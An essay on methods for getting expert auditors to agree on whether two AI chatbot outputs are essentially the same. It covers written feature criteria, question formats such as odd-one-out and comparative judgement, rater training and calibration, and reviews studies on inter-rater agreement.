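2. List the features that bear on the decision. One test is to imagine two answers that differ in a single feature and ask whether the shop would act on it. The deadline, the receipt rule and any excluded goods pass this test. Tone, length and the order of sentences fail it, and the auditors should write that down too, because someone who finds no mention of tone may still count it.
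3. Set a tolerance for each feature. Deadlines differ if they are a day or more apart, if only one answer gives a deadline, or if one is exact and the other vague. Receipt rules differ if a customer without a receipt could return the item under one answer but not under the other, and an answer that doesn't mention a receipt counts as not requiring one. Exclusions differ if one answer rules out goods that the other accepts.
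4. Add borderline examples, each with a verdict and a reason.
5. Fix how the feature verdicts combine. The deadline is decisive, so if the deadlines differ, the pair is different and the auditor can stop there. If they match, a difference in the receipt rule or the exclusions also makes the pair different. Otherwise the pair is the same.

The examples for step 4 might look like this, with each answer compared to answer A ("Return it within 30 days with a receipt"):

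| Other answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B, the chatty version | Same | The deadline and receipt rule match, and tone and length don't count |
| C, with 14 days | Different | The deadlines are 16 days apart |
| D, which adds "No returns on sale items" | Different | D rules out goods that A accepts |
| "Return it within about a month with a receipt." | Different | A customer on day 30 can't be sure of being in time |
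| "Return it within 30 days with a receipt or bank statement." | Different | A customer who lost the receipt could still return the item |

Every auditor who follows the table will now give the same verdict on "about a month". Some people would reject that verdict, especially in a shop whose staff never turn anyone away on day 31, but they can see exactly which rule to dispute. In terms of Tversky's model, the auditors have fixed the weights and the cut-off before seeing the outputs.

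The rule for combining features matters as much as the list of features. If the auditors called a pair the same whenever most features matched, A and C would pass, since only their deadlines differ. Under the rule in step 5, a changed deadline makes two outputs different even if everything else matches.

Checking more features produces more false alarms. If an auditor wrongly sees a difference 5% of the time on each feature, and these mistakes are independent, an auditor who checks three features will wrongly call 14% of equivalent pairs different. With ten features, that rises to 40%. This is a good reason to leave out any feature the shop wouldn't act on.

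These criteria are for only one decision. An audit for condescension would need a different list. In a bias audit, as in the rubric Pfohl and colleagues used, raters may first have to decide whether the two answers should differ.

### Defining "different" by what a user gains

Researchers who measure the variety of AI outputs have had to write similar definitions. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models give varied answers to requests such as "Tell me a riddle". It counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names are the same.

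The definition suits their purpose, and it handles A and B well, because someone who has read A learns nothing useful from B. It works less well for the shop. A customer who has read A would benefit from D's warning about sale items, but one who has read D would gain nothing from A, so the verdict depends on which answer the auditor imagines the customer reading first. The definition fails in an audit for condescension, since nobody benefits from reading a second, more patronising version of the same advice.

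It also leaves the auditor to imagine the user. A customer who only buys at full price gains nothing from D's warning, so two auditors with different customers in mind could reach different verdicts without either misreading the definition.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs, used 1,000 to train a program to apply the definition, and tested it on the other 100. The program matched the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, though an appendix gives 71.0%. Even if 79% is right, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 86%.

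They don't report how often two people agreed on a label, and they list one author as having annotated the data used to train and test the program. The 79% is therefore hard to interpret. If two people applying the definition would agree on only 80% of pairs, the program agrees with a person about as often as another person would. If they would agree on 95%, the program makes many avoidable mistakes.

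The program may also not have learned the definition well for long texts. *GENIE* (2026), a study of novelty in AI-written stories, reports that rewording a story changed the program's novelty score more than changing its plot or setting did, even though rewording doesn't count as a difference under the definition. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues trained the program mainly for shorter outputs.

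### Judging one feature at a time

*GENIE* replaces one overall comparison of two stories with several narrow ones. A language model writes questions about a story, such as who tells it or where it takes place, and sorts them under six features. Another model answers the questions for each story. The two short answers to each question are then compared and rated from 1 (completely different) to 4 (essentially the same, so that one answer could replace the other).

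To check this last step, the researchers hired four freelance annotators, who had experience with language data but weren't experts on fiction. Two of them judged each of 3,000 pairs of answers. Each annotator got through 1,500 pairs in about five hours, or one every 12 seconds, so these were quick verdicts made with written criteria. Their agreement varied a lot by feature:

| Feature | Example question, from a story about an alien in a rainforest | Alpha |
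|---|---|---|
| Perspective | From whose perspective is the story told? | 0.76 |
| Setting | How is the rainforest environment described? | 0.65 |
| Characters | How does the alien change throughout the story? | 0.58 |
| Style | How does the voice influence reader engagement? | 0.53 |
| Plot | What key events drive the plot forward? | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | How does the alien interact with other characters? | 0.43 |
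| All features | | 0.59 |

*GENIE* attributes the high figure for perspective to the small number of possible questions and answers. The number of possible answers seems to matter more, since social atmosphere had about as few questions as perspective (82 versus 79) but the lowest alpha. A story has a first-person narrator or it doesn't, so two answers about perspective usually either match or contradict each other. Two lists of key events can overlap by half, and then each annotator has to decide whether that is a "slight" or a "moderate" similarity.

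The shop's deadline is like perspective, while tone is more like social atmosphere. Auditors who have to judge tone could try asking questions with few possible answers instead. To detect condescension, for instance, they might ask whether an answer explains a word the customer already used correctly, or tells the customer not to worry.

The alphas don't prove that judging by feature improves agreement, because nobody asked the annotators to compare whole stories on overall impression. The researchers had also kept only annotators whose verdicts on 100 practice pairs fitted the guidelines. And a language model had already pulled the short answers out of the stories, so the annotators didn't have to.

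In a smaller check in the same study, three of the researchers examined 270 pairs, each with a story and a copy in which a language model had changed one feature. They scored how fully the copy showed the intended change and how much else had changed. Scoring what else had changed is nearly the same as judging whether the two stories are otherwise basically the same. Agreement, measured by free-marginal kappa, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 on the intended change and from 0.14 to 0.50 on everything else, and it was lower on everything else for five of the six features.

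The most likely explanation for that gap is that people agree more readily about a difference when someone has told them where to look. Part of the gap could also arise because the intended change was present in nearly every copy, and free-marginal kappa tends to be high when almost all items have the same correct answer. But when the model had changed the setting, a majority of the researchers found the intended change in 93% of copies and little other change in 87%, so the answers to both questions were lopsided. Kappa still differed, at 0.52 for the intended change and 0.30 for other changes.

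### What structure achieves in other fields

Other professions have compared structured and unstructured judgement for much longer, though mostly to predict outcomes rather than judge similarity. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues reviewed studies in medicine and psychology that compared experts' overall judgements with a fixed rule for combining information. The rules were somewhat more accurate on average. The experts often did about as well, but they were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

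That result applies most directly to step 5. An auditor who has recorded that the deadlines differ and the receipt rules match can still combine those findings differently from one day to the next, whereas a written rule always combines them the same way. The rule doesn't help the auditor find the deadlines, and it gives consistently wrong verdicts if the auditors left out a feature that matters.

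Similarly, in studies of hiring, interviews predict job performance better when interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score each answer on a set scale than when they converse freely.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony built on such findings in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), which proposes the mediating assessments protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers list a few assessments in advance and score each on its own evidence. They don't discuss the overall decision until all the scores are in. They may then use their intuition, since they have more to base it on than a first impression.

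Kahneman had tried the idea in the 1950s with interviewers for the Israeli army, who rated recruits on six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall score. By his account, that intuitive score predicted recruits' performance about as accurately as the sum of the six ratings, and both predicted it better than the old unstructured interviews had.

An auditor could do the same by recording verdicts on the deadline, the receipt and the exclusions before giving an overall verdict. If the overall verdict conflicts with the rule in step 5, the auditor notes the conflict and someone looks at the pair again.

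The protocol depends on keeping the assessments separate, but a form with separate boxes doesn't guarantee that. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists rated chatbot replies for how severe any harm would be and how likely it was, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Although a severe harm can be very unlikely, the psychiatrists seem to have given one general impression of risk twice. An auditor might keep their impressions apart better by judging the deadline in every pair before starting on the receipts, but they would have to read each answer several times.

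### Two expert panels with very different results

Jafari and colleagues' main finding was that three psychiatrists agreed poorly even with a written rubric, so written criteria do not guarantee agreement. Later in 2026, Jin, Zhang and colleagues reported in *FUSE* that three experts in chemical and biological safety, who also had a written rubric, agreed very closely. Both panels rated the quality or danger of single items, so neither result measures agreement on whether two outputs are the same.

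| | Psychiatrists | Chemical and biological safety experts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems | 50 conversations in which a program pressed a model for dangerous help, and 50 answers to hazardous questions |
| Scales | Eight, from 1 to 5, with a description of each score | Four per task, from 0 to 25, with described score levels, added up to a total out of 100 |
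| Preparation | A 90-minute session with practice ratings | None described |
| Spread of ratings | Each psychiatrist's average was between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5 | Majority verdicts ranged from safe to unsafe |
| ICC for a single expert | 0.09 to 0.30 by scale, 0.27 overall | 0.91 for conversations, 0.85 for answers |

Preparation can't easily explain the gap, because the panel with the practice session agreed less. Adding up four scores explains some of it, since random errors partly cancel out in a total. But the gap remains in a fairer comparison, using the average of all three experts' scores on one scale at a time. The ICC was then between 0.22 and 0.56 for the psychiatrists, and between 0.71 and 0.94 for the safety experts rating answers.

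Differences between the items probably matter a great deal. When the items are all about equally good, less of the variance in the ratings comes from the items, so the ICC falls even if the experts are just as precise. Suppose an expert's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the items' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the ICC is 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.90. If it is only 6 points, the ICC falls to 36 / (36 + 100), or 0.26.

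These invented figures are close to the two panels' results, and some of the real figures also suggest that the psychiatrists weren't much less precise than the safety experts on most scales. The strictest safety expert's average total was 10 to 12 points out of 100 below the most lenient one's. On six of the psychiatrists' eight scales, the gap between the psychiatrists who were most and least generous overall was 10% to 18% of the scale's range.

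On the other two scales, the gap was 31% for empathy and 42% for boundaries, which covers how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Jafari and colleagues learned the cause of the boundaries gap by interviewing the psychiatrists afterwards. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

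A steady difference in strictness would matter less for same-or-different verdicts, because an expert who marks both answers down by the same amount still sees no difference between them. But on boundaries, A and C would also have disagreed about sameness. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, so two replies picked at random would both have got a 2 about 85% of the time. A's scores ranged over 3, 4 and 5, so two random replies would have got the same score from A only about 38% of the time. If equal scores count as "same", C would have called more than twice as many pairs "same" as A did.

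The psychiatrists' questions were also harder to answer from the text alone. Whether a reply helps depends on who reads it and what that person does over the following months. One psychiatrist told the interviewers that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The safety experts could often check the text itself, for example to see whether it gave quantities or steps. They agreed least about innovation, or how far an answer goes beyond what is already public, which also can't be judged from the text alone. Their average scores for it were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25.

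Even the safety experts' agreement was less impressive when they had to give a verdict of safe, borderline or unsafe, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.68. Kappa and ICC aren't directly comparable, but the figures above 0.85 that Jin and colleagues found for scores don't mean an audit team can expect the same for verdicts.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion or practice would have led the psychiatrists to agree. They argue that the disagreement reflects different but defensible views of good care, so settling it would require someone to give up a clinical philosophy. They are probably right that no rubric will make A and C agree on whether a chatbot should always announce that it is an AI.

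But an audit doesn't need them to. If the criteria require an explicit reminder, A can report that a reply lacks one even if A thinks it doesn't need one. Somebody still has to choose the requirement, and that choice favours one view of good care over another. Readers of the audit can at least see the choice and object to it, which they can't do when it is hidden in an average of A's and C's scores.

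### Criteria that change during the work

People often find out what they care about by looking at outputs, although the five steps have auditors write their criteria first. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a small study of developers who graded outputs from the language models of the time. Grading the outputs led the developers to change the criteria they needed for grading.

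The *GENIE* researchers had a similar problem. They had a language model rewrite stories in a different style, then found that many of the results were logs or reports instead of stories. They added a rule that the rewritten text had to be prose. The rule was sensible, and they explained it openly, but they adopted it only after seeing the outputs, and it removed 167 of the 300 style pairs.

An auditor of the shop's chatbot might reach pair 400 before finding one answer that says "30 days from delivery" and another that says "30 days from purchase". The criteria don't cover this difference. The auditor could add a rule, but may have already called earlier pairs with this difference the same. Unless someone rechecks the first 399 pairs, the final count will mix verdicts made under two definitions of "the same".

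Auditors can avoid some later rule changes by first judging a trial batch of perhaps 50 pairs and revising the criteria. They leave those pairs out of the final count. If they still have to change a rule, they can record the date and the reason and judge the affected pairs again.

The more serious danger is that an auditor changes a rule because of the verdicts it would produce. A developer who dislikes the number of "different" verdicts might suggest, halfway through, that a deadline should count as changed only if it moves by a week or more. Ideally, whoever decides on such a change should not know how it would affect that number or which answers came from the new version.

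### What experts notice but cannot state

Some experts object to any written criteria. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and a list of features includes only what someone could put into words. On this view, criteria make experts agree by preventing them from using part of their expertise.

Answer B shows how that could happen. It tells customers to "take your time deciding", but the criteria for the returns audit ignore tone, so every auditor will call A and B the same. Someone who has handled complaints for years might feel uneasy about B without knowing why. Perhaps customers told there is no rush tend to turn up on day 33. If so, the difference in tone affects who gets a refund, and the auditors are wrong to call A and B the same, even though they all agree.

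Defenders of criteria can reply that experts can often state more than they first think. The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe couldn't explain at first how they spotted infections. Researchers later identified the cues by interviewing them in detail, and some of those cues weren't yet in the medical literature. Similarly, if the complaints handler keeps stopping at phrases like "take your time", the auditors can ask what those answers have in common and write a new rule, such as "the answer encourages the customer to delay".

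The reply works only if experts can record their unease, which they couldn't do on a form limited to verdicts on three features. To capture it, the form could end with an overall verdict, as in the mediating assessments protocol, or include a box for "any other difference that might matter".

Some experts feel uneasy because they sense a real difference, while others are reacting to length or a favourite phrase. Auditors could test this on pairs with known answers by comparing the written rule's verdicts with the experts' own overall verdicts. If the experts caught planted differences that the rule missed, the criteria would need another feature. If they mainly added false alarms, the auditors would have good reason to follow the rule.

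## Asking the question in a form experts answer more consistently

Two experts can apply the same written criteria to a pair of outputs, notice the same differences and still disagree, because one requires the outputs to be more alike before calling them "the same". An auditor can avoid this disagreement by asking which outputs are more alike, since the experts then don't have to decide how alike is enough.

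### Four ways to ask about the shop's answers

Answers A and B both give customers 30 days, B more chattily, and C gives them 14. An auditor could ask an expert about them in four ways:

| Format | Question | What the reply reveals | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Are A and C basically the same? | The verdict the audit needs | It depends on the expert's private cut-off |
| Similarity score | How alike are A and C, from 1 to 7? | The size of the difference | Experts use the scale differently |
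| Choice between two pairs | Which are more alike, A and B or A and C? | Which pair is closer | Neither pair gets a verdict |
| Odd-one-out | Which of the three differs most from the other two? | The closest pair of the three | No pair gets a verdict, and the expert must read three answers |

*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) explains that an odd-one-out choice contains two comparisons. An expert who picks C from A, B and C has judged that A is closer to B than to C, and that B is closer to A than to C. The choice doesn't show whether C is further from A or from B.

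The number of possible questions grows much faster for the relative formats:

| Outputs | Pairs | Triplets | Choices between two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 990 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 12,248,775 |

Few projects need every possible comparison. If the shop has 5,000 old answers and 5,000 new answers to the same questions, it needs only 5,000 yes-or-no verdicts to compare them. Researchers who use triplets usually take a sample. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes about 1.45 million odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects, which is less than 0.14% of the possible triplets.

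Relative questions, such as which of three outputs is the odd one out, remove disagreements about the cut-off but not about which features matter. With equal weights, Tversky's formula gives A and B a score of 1, A and C a score of 3, and B and C a score of −1. Experts with cut-offs of 0 and 2 disagree about whether A and B are the same, but both would pick B as the odd one out. An expert who gives the deadline five times the weight would pick C, so the experts still need written criteria.

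The third item can also change which two seem most alike, just as replacing Poland with Norway changed which country people thought most like Austria. If the third answer is "We don't accept returns", an expert will probably pick it as the odd one out and leave A and C together, even though A and C give different deadlines. The expert must also pick an odd one out every time, whether the three answers are harmless rewordings of each other or all incompatible.

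Food scientists use the triangle test, in which tasters get two samples of one product and one of another and pick the odd one out. An auditor could similarly show experts two answers from the old chatbot and one from the new. If nothing has changed, experts should pick the new chatbot's answer about a third of the time. If they pick it in 30 of 60 triplets, luck is an unlikely explanation. They may have noticed only a change in tone, though, so the instructions must specify which kind of difference counts.

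Some evidence suggests that people answer relative questions more consistently. Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) had people judge the similarity of shapes, colours and sizes used in charts by rating pairs, making choices within sets of three, or arranging them in space. One of the sets-of-three formats gave the most consistent results, but it also took the most time and cost the most money.

Even so, people often disagree about triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) cites an estimate that no method could predict more than about 67% of people's odd-one-out choices among pictures of objects, because those choices vary. Guessing would get 33%. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They agreed with one another 75% of the time, compared with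 50% for guessing.

### Comparative judgement and its critics

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind relative judgement in 1927. He assumed that the quality a judge sees in an item varies a little from one look to the next. The chance that a judge prefers one item to another then depends on how large the difference in quality is relative to this variation. With enough comparisons, a researcher can place every item on one scale without asking judges for scores.

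Alastair Pollitt, an exam researcher in Cambridge, applied comparative judgement to schoolwork, where teachers see two pieces of work and say which is better overall. Pollitt's main argument is that a judge's own standard cancels out. If a lenient judge adds the same amount s to two essays of quality a and b, the gap is (a + s) − (b + s), which is still a − b. Pollitt claims in *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012) that the method can generate "extremely reliable results".

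He had in mind trials like the one described in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021). Kimbell had worked on the trial, in which 28 judges assessed 357 portfolios of design work. They made 3,416 comparisons, about 5% of those possible. The resulting scale had a reliability of 0.95, which means that an estimated 95% of the variance in the portfolios' scores reflects real differences rather than error.

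Each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons on average, whereas an ordinary school mark might come from one teacher and perhaps a moderator. Some of the high reliability may therefore come from the number of judgements rather than from comparing. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* examines this possibility.

The judges needed so few comparisons because the software was adaptive. After the first round, it paired portfolios with similar records, since close comparisons are more informative than obvious mismatches. Critics objected to this adaptive pairing. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the process and got reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

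That can happen even if every judge decides by tossing a coin. Some portfolios win their first few contests by luck, and the software then pairs them with other lucky winners. Early winners and early losers seldom meet, so few later results can show that the two groups are equally good, and the software treats the gap between them as real.

The same inflation appeared with real judges. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays. The figure fell to 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing reached only 0.70, yet its scale matched examiners' marks slightly better. The paper's final figures for the last two reliabilities were slightly higher. In another case Kimbell describes, two teams judged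 the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability statistic was 0.95, but the teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64.

The software's developers accepted the criticism. In 2018 Rangel-Smith and Lynch reported simulations in which the inflation was worst in early rounds and with inexpert judges. They recommended pairing items further apart in quality, so that the better one has odds of at least 4.5 to 1 of winning instead of 2 to 1. They advised anyone using that gap to ignore the reliability figure until every item has been through 15 rounds. Kimbell reports that Bramley found these settings sensible but still asked whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a secure result, though it takes more rounds.

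In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that 10 comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend a minimum reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

An auditor could adapt the method by treating each pair of answers as one item and asking experts which of two pairs differs more. For the shop's 5,000 pairs, 10 comparisons per item means 25,000 comparisons, since each covers two items, and an expert has to read four answers for each comparison. The result would be a ranking from most to least different, and someone would still have to choose where "different" begins. The method therefore makes more sense for a few dozen borderline pairs than for a whole audit. The evidence for it is also indirect, because nearly all these judges assessed quality, not sameness.

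### Teachers pick the odd note out

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) used the odd-one-out format with experts and AI outputs. They tested whether automated measures can detect when two texts express the same ideas, using teachers' choices as the standard.

The texts came from two tasks. In one, 11 mathematics teachers and two chatbots wrote notes on what pupils in four lessons seemed to understand. In the other, 32 English teachers and four chatbots gave feedback on 18 pupils' essays. Other teachers then saw three texts at a time about the same lesson or essay and chose the one most different from the other two. Ten mathematics educators made 640 choices and seven English teachers made 458.

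The teachers followed instructions that Nam and colleagues had developed with two mathematics experts and four English experts, who tried them on a few sample tasks. The mathematics educators judged the underlying ideas, and the English teachers judged what the feedback asked the pupil to change. Both groups were told to ignore style, tone and length. Each teacher worked for three to five hours, or roughly three to five minutes per choice.

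Nam and colleagues tested 36 automated measures against the teachers' judgments. Some count shared words, some compare embeddings, and some compare the topics a program finds in each text. The researchers also had LLM judges answer the odd-one-out question directly, five times per triplet.

For each triplet, the researchers compared the teachers' choices with a measure's predictions using the Hellinger distance:

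H = √(1 − Σ√(p·q))

Here p is the share of teachers who picked an item, q is the probability the measure assigns to that item, and Σ sums over the three items. The distance is 0 when the two sets of numbers match and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the teachers' shares for three texts are 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and a model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The sum is √(0 × 0.1) + √(0.3 × 0.2) + √(0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.945, so the distance is √(1 − 0.945), or about 0.23.

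These are some of the average distances, where lower is better:

| Measure | Mathematics notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess (a third for each text) | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Shared words (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embedding (GPT-2 XL) | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Topics (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The LLM judge, GPT-4.1, came closest to the teachers' judgments on both tasks, even though it is now an old model. On mathematics triplets that teachers rated easy, it matched their choice 70.6% of the time, compared with 44.1% on difficult ones. Nam and colleagues recommend using it to sort work before human review, not to replace the reviewers.

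The other measures may be better than they look, because most of them only score pairs, and the researchers had to turn those scores into probabilities. Their formula divides the similarity of A and B by the total similarity of all three pairs to get the probability that C is the odd one out. Suppose a measure always gives the right pair a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.4. It never picks the wrong text, but the formula gives the right one a probability of only 0.5. When the teachers are unanimous, the measure's distance from their choice is 0.541, the same as the LLM judge's average on the mathematics notes. With similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the distance would be about 0.63, close to that of a uniform guess. The share of triplets on which each measure's top choice matched the teachers' would be a fairer comparison.

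A small test points to a clearer weakness in embeddings, which is that their similarity scores can depend on writing style. Nam and colleagues took two mathematics notes that the measures had scored as very different and rewrote both more formally, intending to keep the content the same. The scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%. GPT-4.1's score rose by 5%, and the score from Claude Sonnet 4, another LLM judge, fell by 2%.

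But this was only one pair, chosen for its low similarity, so almost any edit might have raised its scores. The researchers also relied on their own same-or-different judgment when they claimed that the content stayed the same. In one original note, pupils say they would have to add instead of multiplying, but in the rewritten version they discuss whether to add. A mathematics teacher might well consider those different observations about what the pupils understand.

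### Whether the teachers agreed with each other

The uniform guess scored exactly 0.650 on the mathematics notes, with a standard error of zero, which means that no mathematics triplet had a split vote. The distance from a uniform guess is √(1 − √(1/3)), or 0.650, when every recorded choice for a triplet falls on one text, but only 0.43 when two teachers choose different texts.

Probably only one educator judged each triplet. The alternative, that the educators agreed perfectly on every triplet, including the ones they found difficult, is much less likely. The paper's appendix reports that the ten educators produced 640 triplet comparisons, the same as the number of choices, and gives no figure for agreement between them. The mathematics data therefore can't show whether experts agree with each other.

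They also can't show how much worse the LLM judge is than an expert. When two people each make one choice, the distance between their choices is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, so the average distance is how often they disagree. If a second educator had disagreed with the first on 54% of triplets, they would have scored about the same as GPT-4.1.

The essay data are more informative, because the uniform guess scored 0.493 there. For the average to be that low, at least roughly a quarter of the essay triplets must have had split votes. The standard errors in the appendix imply about 120 triplets, or nearly four choices for each. If exactly four teachers had judged every triplet, random choices would have given an average of about 0.31 and complete agreement 0.650, so 0.493 suggests moderate agreement. This is only a rough estimate, since any triplet judged by only one teacher would raise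 the average.

### Comparing formats on the same outputs

Nobody seems to have published a study in which experts judge the same AI outputs in several of these formats. Nam and colleagues compared two formats, but only with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the mathematics notes, its average distance from the teachers was 0.541 when it picked the odd one out and 0.624 when it scored pairs directly. On essay feedback, the distances were 0.374 and 0.452. But the direct scores went through the same formula that penalises other pairwise measures, so some of the difference may come from the formula rather than the format.

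Image research offers a closer parallel with human judges. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes BAPPS, a collection of about 484,000 human judgements on distorted images, including images produced by real image-processing programs. In one task, people chose which of two distorted images was closer to the original. In another, they judged whether a distorted image and the original looked the same or different. According to *LipSim* (2023), the second task was meant to validate the results of the first, not to test which question people answer more consistently.

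In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored the same items on three scales, in random order. A similar design could compare question formats. Each expert could judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot outputs with known answers, once with a yes-or-no question and once as part of a triplet, with half the experts starting with each format. Researchers could then compare agreement and accuracy across the two formats.

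## Training, calibrating and combining experts

Written criteria and a well-chosen question format don't help much if an expert keeps overlooking the deadline and never finds out. Auditors get plenty of practice but little of the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition depends on. Trainers can supply that feedback with known-answer pairs. After the trainee judges a pair, the trainer immediately reveals whether the verdict was right and which words determine the correct answer.

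### Training with feedback

Employers have long used a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, with managers who rate staff. The trainer explains what each score means, using examples of good and bad performance. Trainees then rate a practice case and compare their ratings, and the trainer explains which score the case should have received and why.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of over four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. Among the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which shows how closely a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the correct scores. A manager who scores everyone two points too low can still get a perfect result on this measure. An auditor who consistently scores similarity too low would call too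 many pairs different, so a trainer has to check the cut-off separately by counting how often the auditor calls equivalent pairs different.

The clearest evidence that feedback helps people identify AI text comes from a randomised trial, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and were asked which was which. Those told after each answer whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those told only at the end. Only the first group improved during the session, so its 65.1% average, which includes early answers, probably understates its accuracy by the end.

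Feedback seems to have helped partly by weakening people's bad habit of assuming that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Both groups did better when that assumption was correct, but the difference was much larger for people without feedback. Feedback might similarly help an auditor stop treating similar length as a sign of similar content. But the participants were mostly students and graduates, not experts, and they were identifying the human author, not judging whether two texts were basically the same.

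Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, tested raters of AI outputs before and after training. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology scored mental health conversations with chatbots on 20 attributes, such as whether a reply tried to solve the user's problem. The researchers compared the trainees' scores with the consensus of the three experts who had written the criteria. The trainees then attended a workshop about their disagreements and scored a second set.

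After training, six of the seven trainees moved closer to the experts, from an average match of 74.2% to 78.8%. The seventh fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped that person from the panel. With all seven included, the average gain was 3.8 percentage points. An easier second set or practice alone could explain a gain that small, because no comparison group skipped the workshop. Onboarding and workshops took only 15 hours, compared with 163 hours for the main scoring, although the experts had spent another 40 hours on the manual and their own calibration.

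Training also has limits. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of training together, their kappas were still only 0.45 to 0.64.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) got a better result with six licensed clinicians who rated how safely chatbots handled users at risk of suicide. The clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 after training, with a check and general feedback after every 30 conversations. But the main results include no figure from before the training, so they don't show how much it helped. All six clinicians also worked for the company that developed the rubric, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and culture may have raised their agreement.

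Nobody seems to have trained experts to judge whether two AI outputs are basically the same and measured their accuracy before and after. Training with feedback would still plausibly help, especially for differences with a checkable answer. Whether an output is condescending has no checkable answer, so trainees can only learn to match the judgment of whoever wrote the answer key.

### Whether experts know when they are right

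An expert is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the share of verdicts they get right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence should be correct. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far an expert's confidence is from the results:

B = (1/n) Σ(p − o)²

Here n is the number of pairs, p is the expert's confidence in each verdict, and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

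Suppose an expert says "90% sure" on ten pairs and is right on seven. Each correct verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each mistake adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as for someone who says "50% sure" every time. An expert who is also right on seven but says "70% sure" each time scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

A third expert also gets seven right. They are 90% confident on five pairs and get all five right, and 50% confident on the other five and get two right. This expert scores 0.13. Their confidence ratings are also the most useful to an audit team, which can send the five doubtful pairs to someone else.

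Brier scores are comparable only when experts judge the same pairs. If 5% of the pairs in a batch differ, someone who answers "same, 95% sure" every time without reading them will score about 0.05.

Without feedback, strong confidence can be a warning sign. In the trial by Milička and colleagues, people who got no feedback were least accurate when they gave the highest confidence rating, getting more than half of those answers wrong. People who got feedback were much more accurate at that rating. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7), so feedback mainly changed which answers people felt sure about. Still, calibration improved only modestly, since the overall link between confidence and accuracy wasn't statistically significant even with feedback.

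Confidence is a poor basis for choosing between experts. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, more confident people are no more accurate on average, but a person's confidence in a particular judgement may contain useful information. An audit team should therefore compare each expert's less confident verdicts with that expert's more confident ones, and should not defer to whoever is most confident.

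### What extra experts add

The average of several experts' scores is usually more reliable than one expert's score, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the reliability R of the average rating from k experts, where r is the reliability of one expert. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had a single-expert reliability of 0.27. Averaging the ratings of three of them would raise reliability to about 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take about eleven.

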